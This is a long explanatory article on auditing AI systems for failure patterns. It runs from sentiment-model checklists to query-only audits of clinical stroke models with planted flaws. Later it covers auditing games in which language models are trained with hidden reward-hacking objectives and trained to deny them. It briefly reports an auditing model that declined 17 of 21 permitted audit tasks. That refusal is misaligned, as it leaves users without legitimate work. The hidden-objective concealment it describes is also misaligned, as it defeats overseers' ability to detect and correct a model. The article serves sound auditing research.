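| Plainly positive or negative sentences | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
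| Change a location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

The researchers published the tests that produced many failures, so the table shows where these systems were weak rather than their overall quality. Each rate also covers only the sentences in one test. If 1% of a customer's posts put the negation at the end, failing on all of them adds only one percentage point to the customer's overall error rate.

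Testers have to describe a pattern narrowly, as BERT's results show. BERT was right on 91.5% of the held-out reviews that contained a negation, so a subgroup rate for "sentences with a negation" would have looked fine, but it failed 84.8% of the time when the negation came at the end.

### Whether a checklist helps testers

Microsoft's sentiment team had already tested its product extensively and fixed many faults that customers had reported. In a session of about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, the team came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it had not known about.

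In a controlled study, the researchers also gave 18 people two hours to test a version of BERT that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six had the list of abilities, and six had the list and the template software. The unaided participants found an average of 2.2 bugs each that they considered worth fixing, those with the list found 5.5, and those with both found 6.2. Participants rated their own bugs, but a person who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

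Most of the gain came with the list, which suggests that unaided testers mainly lacked ideas about what to test. Templates did more to increase the number of cases per test, which rose from between five and seven to 198. If seven sentences produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 35%. With 198 sentences, that upper limit falls to 1.5%.

### What a changed word proves

An invariance test is a paired query, like the experiment with invented résumés. If the service always gives the same output for the same text, the test can show that changing the location named in a tweet changed the output. It also gives a minimum error rate, because when two versions of a tweet deserve the same rating and get different ones, at least one rating is wrong. Nobody had labelled the tweets, but Google's service failed on 20.8% of the pairs, so at least 10.4% of its ratings in that test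 were wrong.

The result does not show why the service relied on the location. Its training text may have contained more complaints about some places than others, or the model may have handled rare words badly whatever they meant. Either would produce the same failures, but more swaps could distinguish between these explanations, for instance by replacing Cuba with an equally rare place name or with a rare word that isn't a place. Finding the source of a dependence on places would require examining the training text or retraining the model on text with complaints spread evenly across places.

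Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the sentence said the woman was not a doctor, it wrongly chose her only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. Its errors therefore depended on both the job and whether the name was male or female. A stereotype in the training text is the obvious explanation, but these tests did not examine that text.

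### The same tests on large language models

Researchers have since run invariance-type tests on general-purpose language models, under the name "metamorphic testing". *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 rules for changing an input to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. The average failure rate was 18% in about 550,000 tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. Failure rates for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%.

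Some of these failures were not errors by the model. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that the researchers checked 937 of them by hand and found that between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the rule and the task. A rewording meant to preserve the meaning can easily change the right answer, and then a different output is correct. Testers should therefore check a sample of failures for each rule before calling its failure rate an error rate.

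Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. An invariance test therefore needs a control in which the tester sends the unchanged prompt twice. If the answer changes in 10% of those pairs and in 18% of pairs where the prompt was reworded, the rewording accounts for only about 8 of those 18 percentage points.

Randomness can also hide rare failures. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has an 82% chance of passing ten trials in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tries to predict from a few trials which prompts are worth testing many more times, then checks the predictions with deeper sampling on held-out prompts. Software labelled the responses, and on 200 of them it agreed with a human rater 80% of the time. About a fifth of the responses it flagged as failures were not failures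 according to the human, and it missed about a quarter of the failures the human found. Because the labels are this unreliable, a small difference between two groups of prompts may come from labelling errors.

### Finding patterns nobody thought to test

Testers can only write a checklist for problems they have thought of. Researchers have tried at least three ways to find the others.

In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) studied a program that captions photographs. One component names the objects and activities it detects, a second turns those words into possible captions without access to the image, and a third picks the best caption. The researchers had crowd workers judge the captions for 1,000 images, grouped the images by content, and fitted decision trees to predict which captions people would find unsatisfactory.

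People were satisfied with 57.8% of the captions overall and 80% of those for baseball scenes. But when the researchers grouped images by what the program had detected, satisfaction in the baseball group was only 62.8%, which suggests that the program often detected baseball where there was none. It also detected a cat in 20% of the images, though only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of those detections were wrong. In the baseball group, captions were usually wrong if the program had also detected a kite.

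These comparisons locate a fault more precisely than a list of bad captions, but they require access to the output of each component. They also show only that bad detections and bad captions occur together. To test whether the detector causes the bad captions, someone has to correct its words and rerun the rest of the program. The team had collected such corrections for an earlier study.

A second approach automates the search. The program Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) needs only labelled inputs and the model's outputs. It represents each input as a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar numbers, and looks for clusters of inputs on which the model makes the same kind of mistake. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one that best describes each cluster.

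The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak subgroups, many of which they had planted. Others have similarly planted flaws in clinical models to score audits that rely only on queries. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, while no earlier method found more than 23%. On ordinary photographs, the first name it suggested for a subgroup was correct in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

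A search that misses 64% of weak subgroups is more useful when it finds something than when it doesn't. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one weak subgroup. Finding nothing would lower that chance only to 39%, even if the search never raised a false alarm. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security. Similar searches now exist for language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026), for example, splits its search between exploring new topics and refining known failures, then groups the failures into general descriptions.

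### Reports from users

Users can also notice patterns that developers would never have looked for. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) studied a program that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, with over 99% accuracy. They showed crowd workers some of its mistakes and collected 163 written reports on why the workers thought it had failed. Ten machine-learning practitioners then looked for patterns in the reports. Seven independently suggested thin, clear or missing rims, and five suggested dark or tinted lenses.

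Such reports can't give an error rate because they don't show how many people with clear frames the program got right. The Austin school district's record of passings has the same limitation. The suggested reason for the errors may also be wrong. In an example from Cabrera and colleagues, people with clear glasses also happened to wear them low on the nose, which could be the actual cause.

The researchers' software therefore offers two checks. A developer can test the pattern by collecting new photographs of people wearing clear frames and counting the errors. The developer can also test the cause by darkening the frames in a photograph the program got wrong and seeing whether the output changes.

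The patterns also helped the researchers repair the program. They retrained it with 673 extra photographs chosen to match the reported weaknesses. At almost every training set size they tried, it did better than a version retrained with 644 other new photographs. The advantage shrank as the original training set grew.

A developer who waits for complaints will miss most failures, because users often don't notice them or don't complain. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the original answers, from 2024, with answers from three newer models, there were far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense. The complaints that do arrive may also overrepresent failures that are easy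 to see.

### Patterns that appear by chance

All of these methods compare many groups, so some groups will look bad by luck. Suppose a model errs on exactly 5% of cases in every subgroup, and a tester examines 200 subgroups of 50 cases each. The chance that a given subgroup contains six or more errors, which is a rate of at least 12%, is

P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(50, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.038

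Multiplying by 200 gives 7.6, so the tester should expect seven or eight subgroups to have a measured error rate more than twice the true rate. The tester can probably invent a plausible reason for each.

One remedy is a stricter standard, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of subgroups. A 5% risk then becomes 0.025% for each subgroup, and a subgroup needs at least ten errors in 50 cases to be flagged. This prevents most false alarms, but a subgroup with a true error rate of 12% would reach ten errors only about 7% of the time.

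Testers usually do better to use the first round to identify suspect subgroups, then test those on fresh cases. The tester could take the eight worst subgroups and draw 200 new cases from each, which means labelling 1,600 more cases. With only eight comparisons, the same correction requires 19 errors in 200 to flag a subgroup. A subgroup with a true error rate of 12% would reach that threshold almost 90% of the time, and would be flagged in both rounds about half the time. Adding the original 50 cases to the new ones would bias the result, because the subgroup was chosen for its high error rate on those cases.

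When a tester expects many real patterns, it can make sense to control the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of reported patterns that are false. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does this for changes in a model's behaviour. This control covers only the patterns that the tests find. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on the collection of prompts and may miss rare failures.

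### Choosing tests during an audit

Auditors often look at each result before choosing the next test case, and they stop when they have seen enough. This makes standard significance tests unreliable. An auditor who recalculates the test after every case and stops as soon as the result is significant will eventually report a failure in a system that has none.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that allows both habits. The method starts from the claim that the system meets a target accuracy in every subgroup above a certain size (5% of inputs in the experiments), and the auditor bets against that claim.

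Suppose the target is 95% accuracy, and the auditor bets that the accuracy in some subgroup is only 80%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05, which is 4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the accuracy really is 95%, the expected multiplier is

0.05 × (0.20/0.05) + 0.95 × (0.80/0.95) = 0.20 + 0.80 = 1

The auditor cannot expect to gain from such a bet, and will tend to lose if the accuracy is higher than 95%. Changing subgroups or stopping early doesn't help. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who stops at 20 and reports a failure has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Four errors in the first 18 cases would be enough, since 4⁴ × 0.842¹⁴ is about 23.

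The auditor may choose the subgroup but must draw each case from it at random. Twenty prompts that someone picked because they looked likely to fail do not qualify. A successful bet shows only that at least one subgroup falls short. To identify a particular subgroup as a failure pattern, the auditor still has to test it on fresh cases.

The researchers tried the method on software that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories still learned to focus on the worst ones. In a separate experiment with science questions, an auditor told where the planted weakness was could prove it in 15 to 25 cases.

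Auditors can also use the method to pass a system after a minimum number of cases, set in advance. How much a pass means depends on how well the auditor searched. In the experiment with science questions, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a planted weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake a pass for evidence that the system is reliable everywhere. They have so far tested the method only with automated auditors, so how well it works with human ones is unknown.

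### What a failure record should contain

Another tester can check a pattern only if the first tester recorded exactly what they did. The table shows a possible record for one CheckList result, Google's failures on sentences that end in a negation.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs | The full list of sentences, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." |
| System version | Google Cloud's Natural Language service, November 2019 |
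| Settings | The range of scores treated as neutral; any negative rating counts as a failure |
| Failures and trials | 90.4%, with the number of sentences |
| Comparison group | Plainly positive or negative sentences without a negation, 15.0% |
| How the tester found it | A planned test of negation, with a list of all the other tests, including those that found nothing |
| Confirmation | Similar results in April 2020 |

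Without a comparison group, a reader can't tell whether negation is the problem or the service is bad at short sentences. The list of other tests lets a reader judge how likely the pattern is to be due to chance. For a language model, the settings should include the instructions that come before the prompt, the degree of randomness and the number of attempts per prompt.

The version is the entry most likely to go out of date, since a company can replace the model behind an online service without changing the service's name. The exact inputs remain useful because anyone can run them again on the new version.

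Developers can already publish such records in model cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a short document giving its intended uses, decision thresholds, evaluation data and error rates for separate and combined groups. They included the model's version partly so that users could match known bugs to the right version. They did not suggest reporting how many groups the developer searched or whether fresh data confirmed a weakness, although both would fit under "Caveats and Recommendations".

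Outsiders can also use these documents as a source of tests. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes safety claims from model cards and similar reports, matches them to prompts, and varies the prompts in search of a counterexample. This method cannot check claims about things that users never see. A single counterexample refutes a claim that a model always refuses a certain request. If the developer claims only that the model usually refuses, the tester needs to count failures and trials, and the developer needs to have defined "usually."

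## Clinical models with planted flaws, audited by queries alone

Someone who searches an ordinary model for failure patterns can't score the search, because nobody knows how many patterns there were to find. Researchers can solve this by planting a flaw without telling the auditor and checking whether the auditor reports it. Liu and Yang (2026) did this with models that predict how stroke patients will fare, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. Their auditor was a language model that could only query the stroke models. It found almost every planted flaw, but it also reported problems in most of its runs on models with no planted flaw.

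### Whether explanations reveal known faults

In earlier work, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers to test explanation methods, including the saliency maps that DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 detectors. In one test they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network on the pictures. The network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in view, so it had learned the background shortcut. The saliency maps correctly highlighted the background.

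The maps did worse on other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a network trained with the correct label. Some methods produced almost the same map after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers firmly rejected the models with flipped labels or random weights, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. They were less sure about the model with the shortcut, and some recommended selling it, although most said the map highlighted an unexpected part of the picture.

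The researchers in that experiment knew which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined cases where the tester doesn't. The team trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one of the answers. Saliency maps could confirm that a model relied on the tag if the tester examined images containing it. On images without the tag, the maps gave little sign of a fault. They also tended to highlight the tag even in models that ignored it, which caused false alarms. In a study with 200 participants, those who had not heard about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw.

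### Twenty-four flawed copies of eight stroke models

Liu and Yang gave their auditor only the models' predictions and used no explanation method. Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. They trained the models on the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995 and kept later patients for testing. Each model used 25 facts recorded when a patient entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure and type of stroke.

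They trained four kinds of model: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (which mostly adds up a separate curve for each input), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79.

The models express a risk p as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a risk of 50% and negative for lower risks. From each model f, the researchers made three flawed copies by adding a function δ to the output for a patient x:

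f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

- For an under-predicted subgroup, δ = −1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being a woman with the most extensive type of stroke, and 0 for everyone else.
- For a reversed risk factor, δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value, usually "absent".
- For an implausible step, δ = +1 or −1 for every patient above a cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

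One of the reversals affected visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, in the logistic regression for death. In the clean model, the disorder raised the log-odds of death by 0.29 on average. For a patient whose risk without the disorder is 24% (log-odds of −1.14), the clean model gives −1.14 + 0.29 = −0.85 with the disorder, a risk of 30%. The flaw adds −2 × 0.29 = −0.58, which lowers the log-odds to −1.43 and the risk to 19%, so the disorder appears protective in the flawed copy.

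The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could write and run code that sent invented patients to a stroke model and returned their log-odds, but it had no access to weights, patient records or outcomes. It audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions, with a median of 12 tool calls and 16 minutes per run. The researchers used the same prompt for a clean model and its flawed copies. They did not mention planted flaws in the prompt, but they asked for problems of exactly the three kinds they had planted.

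Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages exposed the code that added the flaw. This could have broken the blinding, so they removed the code from the messages. After the runs, they used a program to search all 1,219 tool calls for attempts to look inside the tool and found none.

### Why 72 runs count as 24

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on a model always agreed, so the second and third added no information about how many flaws the auditor would find. If each model gets m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs are worth

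n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 72 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 24

independent ones. The 95% interval is therefore 80% to 99%. Treating the 72 runs as independent would have given about 88% to 99%.

A script that the researchers wrote for the audit found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of ten established risk factors. Even so, an early version found no planted subgroup in a trial on simulated outcomes, and they had to revise it before the audit. Finding 24 flaws rather than 23 is no evidence that the script is better, since a method that finds 24 out of 24 could still miss about 12% of such flaws.

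The auditor missed only one flaw, the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder, which was the smallest of the reversals. Its size may not fully explain the miss, because the auditor always found the reversed effect of atrial fibrillation in a neural network, which was hardly larger. That reversal changed the affected patients' log-odds by 0.63 on average, compared with 0.58 in the missed case. The auditor didn't have the script's list of risk factors, so it may have measured the effect of visuospatial disorder correctly without recognising it as wrong. Liu and Yang have published the replies, so readers can check whether they describe the reversed effect.

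Queries can also test rare cases that ordinary test data barely covers. One flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious. Only 1% of patients were unconscious, so a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, but an auditor who invents the patients can make all of them unconscious. GPT-6 Astra found this flaw in all three runs.

### False alarms

The 96 runs produced 1,132 problem reports, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them by querying the stroke models again. A report of a step or subgroup passed if the effect was at least 0.25 in the reported direction, enough to raise a risk from 30% to 35.5%. A report that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction passed if the factor's average effect was negative. Of the checked reports, 60% failed, although the researchers had expected no more than 10% to fail.

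| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Real, but too small or only in some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 459 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 491 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but had a small effect. But the prompt had asked only for problems that a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected, and a long list of tiny steps doesn't meet that description even if every step exists. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find. The researchers chose the categories after seeing the results, so the 15% is less reliable than the 60%.

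Reports of a wrong direction were the least reliable. At least 21 of the 22 that passed were the planted reversals. Of the 92 reports that were not planted reversals, at most one passed, and the researchers could not find 62 of them in the model.

The auditor reported more problems in clean models than in flawed ones, an average of 17.3 per run against 10.0. Both groups contained the same mix of model types, so that can't explain the difference. Perhaps the auditor listed fewer minor problems once it had a serious one to report. The type of model mattered even more, with 1.5 reports per run for logistic regressions and 22.5 for explainable boosting machines. The predictions of boosting machines and boosted trees change in steps, so an auditor that lists every step will always have plenty to report.

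The instructions may also have lengthened the lists. They told GPT-6 Astra to choose the most defensible option, give its best estimate and add no warnings. This wording came from an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), in which the model had declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks under a default instruction. The stroke audit used only the new wording, so the effect on the number of reports is unknown.

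The auditor reported at least one problem in 88% of runs on clean models and at least 96% of runs on flawed ones, so a user learns almost nothing from the fact that it reported one. If one model in ten has a flaw like those in the experiment, a report raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 11%.

The order of the reports is more informative. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models. On clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. Some of those six may have been real flaws, because "clean" means only that nobody planted one. If a user checks the first problem and it passes, the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to about 30%.

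### A surrogate with 128 terms

The auditor also had to write a surrogate, a formula that imitates the stroke model's outputs. The formula could contain linear terms, products of two inputs, and hinge terms such as 0.05 × max(age − 70, 0), which adds nothing up to age 70 and 0.05 for each year after that.

Liu and Yang scored each surrogate on the later patients by its R², the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces. The auditor's mean was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate fitted by an analyst. The auditor's formulas were longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. Their log-odds differed from the model's by 0.126 on average, enough to turn a risk of 30% into about 33%. The neural networks were hardest to imitate, with a mean R² of 0.941. Seeing the weights of the two clean networks hardly helped.

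A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a serious flaw. A one-unit shift in the log-odds of 6% of patients contributes 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056, to the variance of the log-odds. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.3 across patients, roughly what an AUC of 0.79 implies, their variance is 1.69, and a surrogate that missed only this flaw would still have an R² of about 0.97. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found the same weakness in other explanation models, which were often significantly less faithful for disadvantaged groups than on average.

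Researchers disagree about whether to call such a formula an explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues against doing so, because a formula that performs almost identically to a model may use completely different features. The R² can't rule this out, because patients with extensive strokes usually have several deficits at once, and a formula could use the wrong deficit and still match the model on real patients.

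Paired queries on invented patients are better evidence because they show which inputs change the output and by how much, even for deficits that usually occur together. They explain a prediction in terms of the patient's characteristics, which may be all a doctor needs to challenge it. They do not show how the model computes its output, since the same formula could match the outputs of a neural network or a set of trees. At 128 terms, the formula is also too long to understand quickly. It is mainly useful for making claims about the model's behaviour that someone else can test.

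### Relationships that did not hold in later patients

A model trained on thousands of patients may have learned something doctors don't know, so Liu and Yang also asked the auditor for relationships a doctor would not expect. The auditor listed 601 for the eight clean models. Liu and Yang tested each relationship on the later patients by adding it to a regression on all 25 inputs. They counted it as holding if its effect had the predicted direction and the 95% interval excluded zero.

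Only 68 of the 601 (11%) held, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs with random directions. All 17 established relationships used as a control held, so the test could detect strong effects, but it may have missed weak ones.

A conventional regression scan of the training data did better at first, with 28% of its 101 candidates holding, but its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When the researchers dropped every candidate that failed the same test on the training patients, the rates were similar, 33% for the auditor and 30% for the scan. Counting each relationship once per outcome, the auditor had 19 relationships left that held, and the scan had also found 16 of them.

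A flexible model picks up chance patterns in its training patients' data. An accurate description of the model includes these patterns, so the auditor could describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the patients.

### Where a flaw came from

Liu and Yang added the planted flaws inside the tool, after the stroke model had computed its output, so even a perfect surrogate would not have revealed where the flaws came from. A flawed copy had the same weights as the clean model, and an auditor who inspected those weights would have found nothing wrong.

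The same failure pattern can come from training data. In their earlier study, Liu and Yang simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a small network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as would happen if families had taken these patients home to die. The network's log-odds of death for this group were 1.6 too low. GPT-6 Astra found the group in all three runs with queries alone and in all three runs where it also had the weights.

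For both flaws, an auditor would report that the model predicts too low a risk for a group of patients, but the flaws need different repairs. A vendor could remove the first by deleting the added code. Fixing the second requires better death records, because retraining on the old ones would reproduce the flaw.

Recorded outcomes could help distinguish a shift added to the model's output from deaths missing from the records. If the output was shifted, more patients in the group will die than the model predicts, but if deaths are missing, the records will match the predictions, just as spending records matched the health score. The stroke auditor had no outcomes, so it could not measure an error rate. It called a group's predicted risk too low when it was below what the patients' other characteristics implied, but some groups really do have a lower risk than that.

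In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) added actual outcomes to this kind of audit. They trained one transparent model to imitate a black-box risk score and another to predict the outcomes, then compared the two. A statistical test suggested that their dataset for COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict reoffending, lacked at least one important input to the score. Unlike the stroke auditor, an auditor who doesn't know all of a model's inputs can't vary each one in turn.

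### Flaws that nobody announces

The 96% applies to large flaws of three kinds that the prompt named, planted one at a time. Taking one unit off the log-odds turns a risk of 30% into 14%. Real flaws may be smaller or have less sharp boundaries. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues that planted faults should look natural, and a shift of exactly one unit at a sharp boundary doesn't. The prompt's hint also made the auditor more like the participants in the 2022 study who had heard about possible shortcuts than like those who hadn't. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what the auditor would find without the hint.

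An audit's success can depend heavily on the kind of flaw. In clinical language models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that an auditing agent recovered racial bias more successfully than gender or age bias. The stroke audit used only one auditor and one dataset. That dataset is public and well studied, so GPT-6 Astra may have known some of the trial's results, which could have helped it propose relationships. The stroke study is a preprint, and its authors recorded their plan in a private repository, so outsiders could not see it in advance.

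In a separate preprint, *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention, and planted flaws through the training data. With at most 150 queries, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 found all five broad flaws it was given, such as a rule the network ignored, but only one of three hidden triggers. The trigger applied when a request named a missing structure and the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. About one in 400 of the researchers' randomly generated requests met both conditions, so 150 random queries would have had a 31% chance of including one.

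Claude Opus 5.5 also had difficulty declaring networks healthy. With only the weights, it cleared just two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. With queries, it cleared the one healthy network it was given, but a single case is weak evidence of how often it would raise a false alarm.

Because the hospital's rules fitted into a short program, Nusrat and Nusrat could also compare each network's decisions with the correct ones without using a language model. On about 400,000 requests, every flawed network made at least 354 errors and no healthy network made more than three. Running all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds. For a stroke patient, no such program can supply the correct answer, which is not known until six months later.

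## Language models trained with a hidden objective

Nusrat and Nusrat could check every decision of their radiotherapy networks against a short program, but no such program exists for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. If its developer has trained it to favour one country's interests in policy discussions, most of its answers will be good, and each slanted answer may look reasonable by itself. To test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective like this, researchers train a language model to have one and ask auditors to find it.

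### Four teams and one model

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a test of this kind, known as an auditing game. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective and then trained it to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means scoring well in training with answers people don't want. People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers collect some human ratings and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rest. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those scores can be wrong.

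*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found a language model's hidden objective. Auditors can therefore uncover such an objective, but four teams are too few to show how reliably they do so, since the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

Researchers can run an automated investigator on the same game as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one from a language model and gave it tools for chatting with the target, analysing data and examining the target's internals. Under realistic conditions, it solved the game in 13% of its attempts. It had several kinds of evidence, so limited access can't be the only reason it failed so often.

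### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

An auditing tool that works on one model may not work on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. The behaviours included flattering the user, preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes the tests for an impossible problem and then presenting it as a complete solution.

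The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues. The instructions for writing the documents include a sample story about a fictional Oxford study. In the story, chatbots exploit errors in reward models, and the public shares AI-generated recipes with chocolate where it doesn't belong. A second round of training, in a milder or a stronger form, then taught the models not to admit the behaviour. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two forms of second-round training gave 56 models.

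The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. Three of these tools only send text to the model and read what comes back:

- Text completion gives the model the beginning of a text to continue, outside any conversation.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
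- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets it write the rest.

In the assisted versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

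| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Five tools that read or alter internals (average) | Yes | About 35% |

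The last figure combines results that Sheshadri and colleagues report separately. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder second round, while the average stayed near 34% on models trained with conversations and the milder round. After the stronger round, the tools lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Honesty steering accounted for much of the loss. It succeeded in only 22.3% of runs, while the other four tools averaged between 38% and 39%.

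No tool that used the model's internals beat the best tools that only queried the model, but the query tools' lead depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Assisted text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents may reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a text, which would make these models unusually easy for this tool. On models trained with conversations and the stronger second round, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

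*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures interpretability tools by how much they help another model predict a language model's behaviour, warns that it is unclear whether such results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. AuditBench also can't show how often its investigator would report problems in a healthy model, because the benchmark includes no healthy models. An investigator that always makes ten guesses would report problems in every one. Liu and Yang did include clean stroke models in their audit, and their auditor, which could only query the models, reported problems in most of the clean ones.

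### What each kind of evidence contributed

Conversation alone was enough to reveal behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It also revealed a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. The investigator seldom got a confession, but it didn't need one because it could observe the behaviour.

Reading summaries of another auditor's tests sometimes made the investigator worse. One tool supplied summaries of 50 test conversations that an auditing program called Petri had held with the target. With the summaries, the investigator identified models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and many of their questions followed up on ideas from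 the summaries.

To use a model's internals, an auditor has to turn its activity into something readable. Each layer of a language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, so looking at the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such a list, x, as a sum of a few patterns:

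x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

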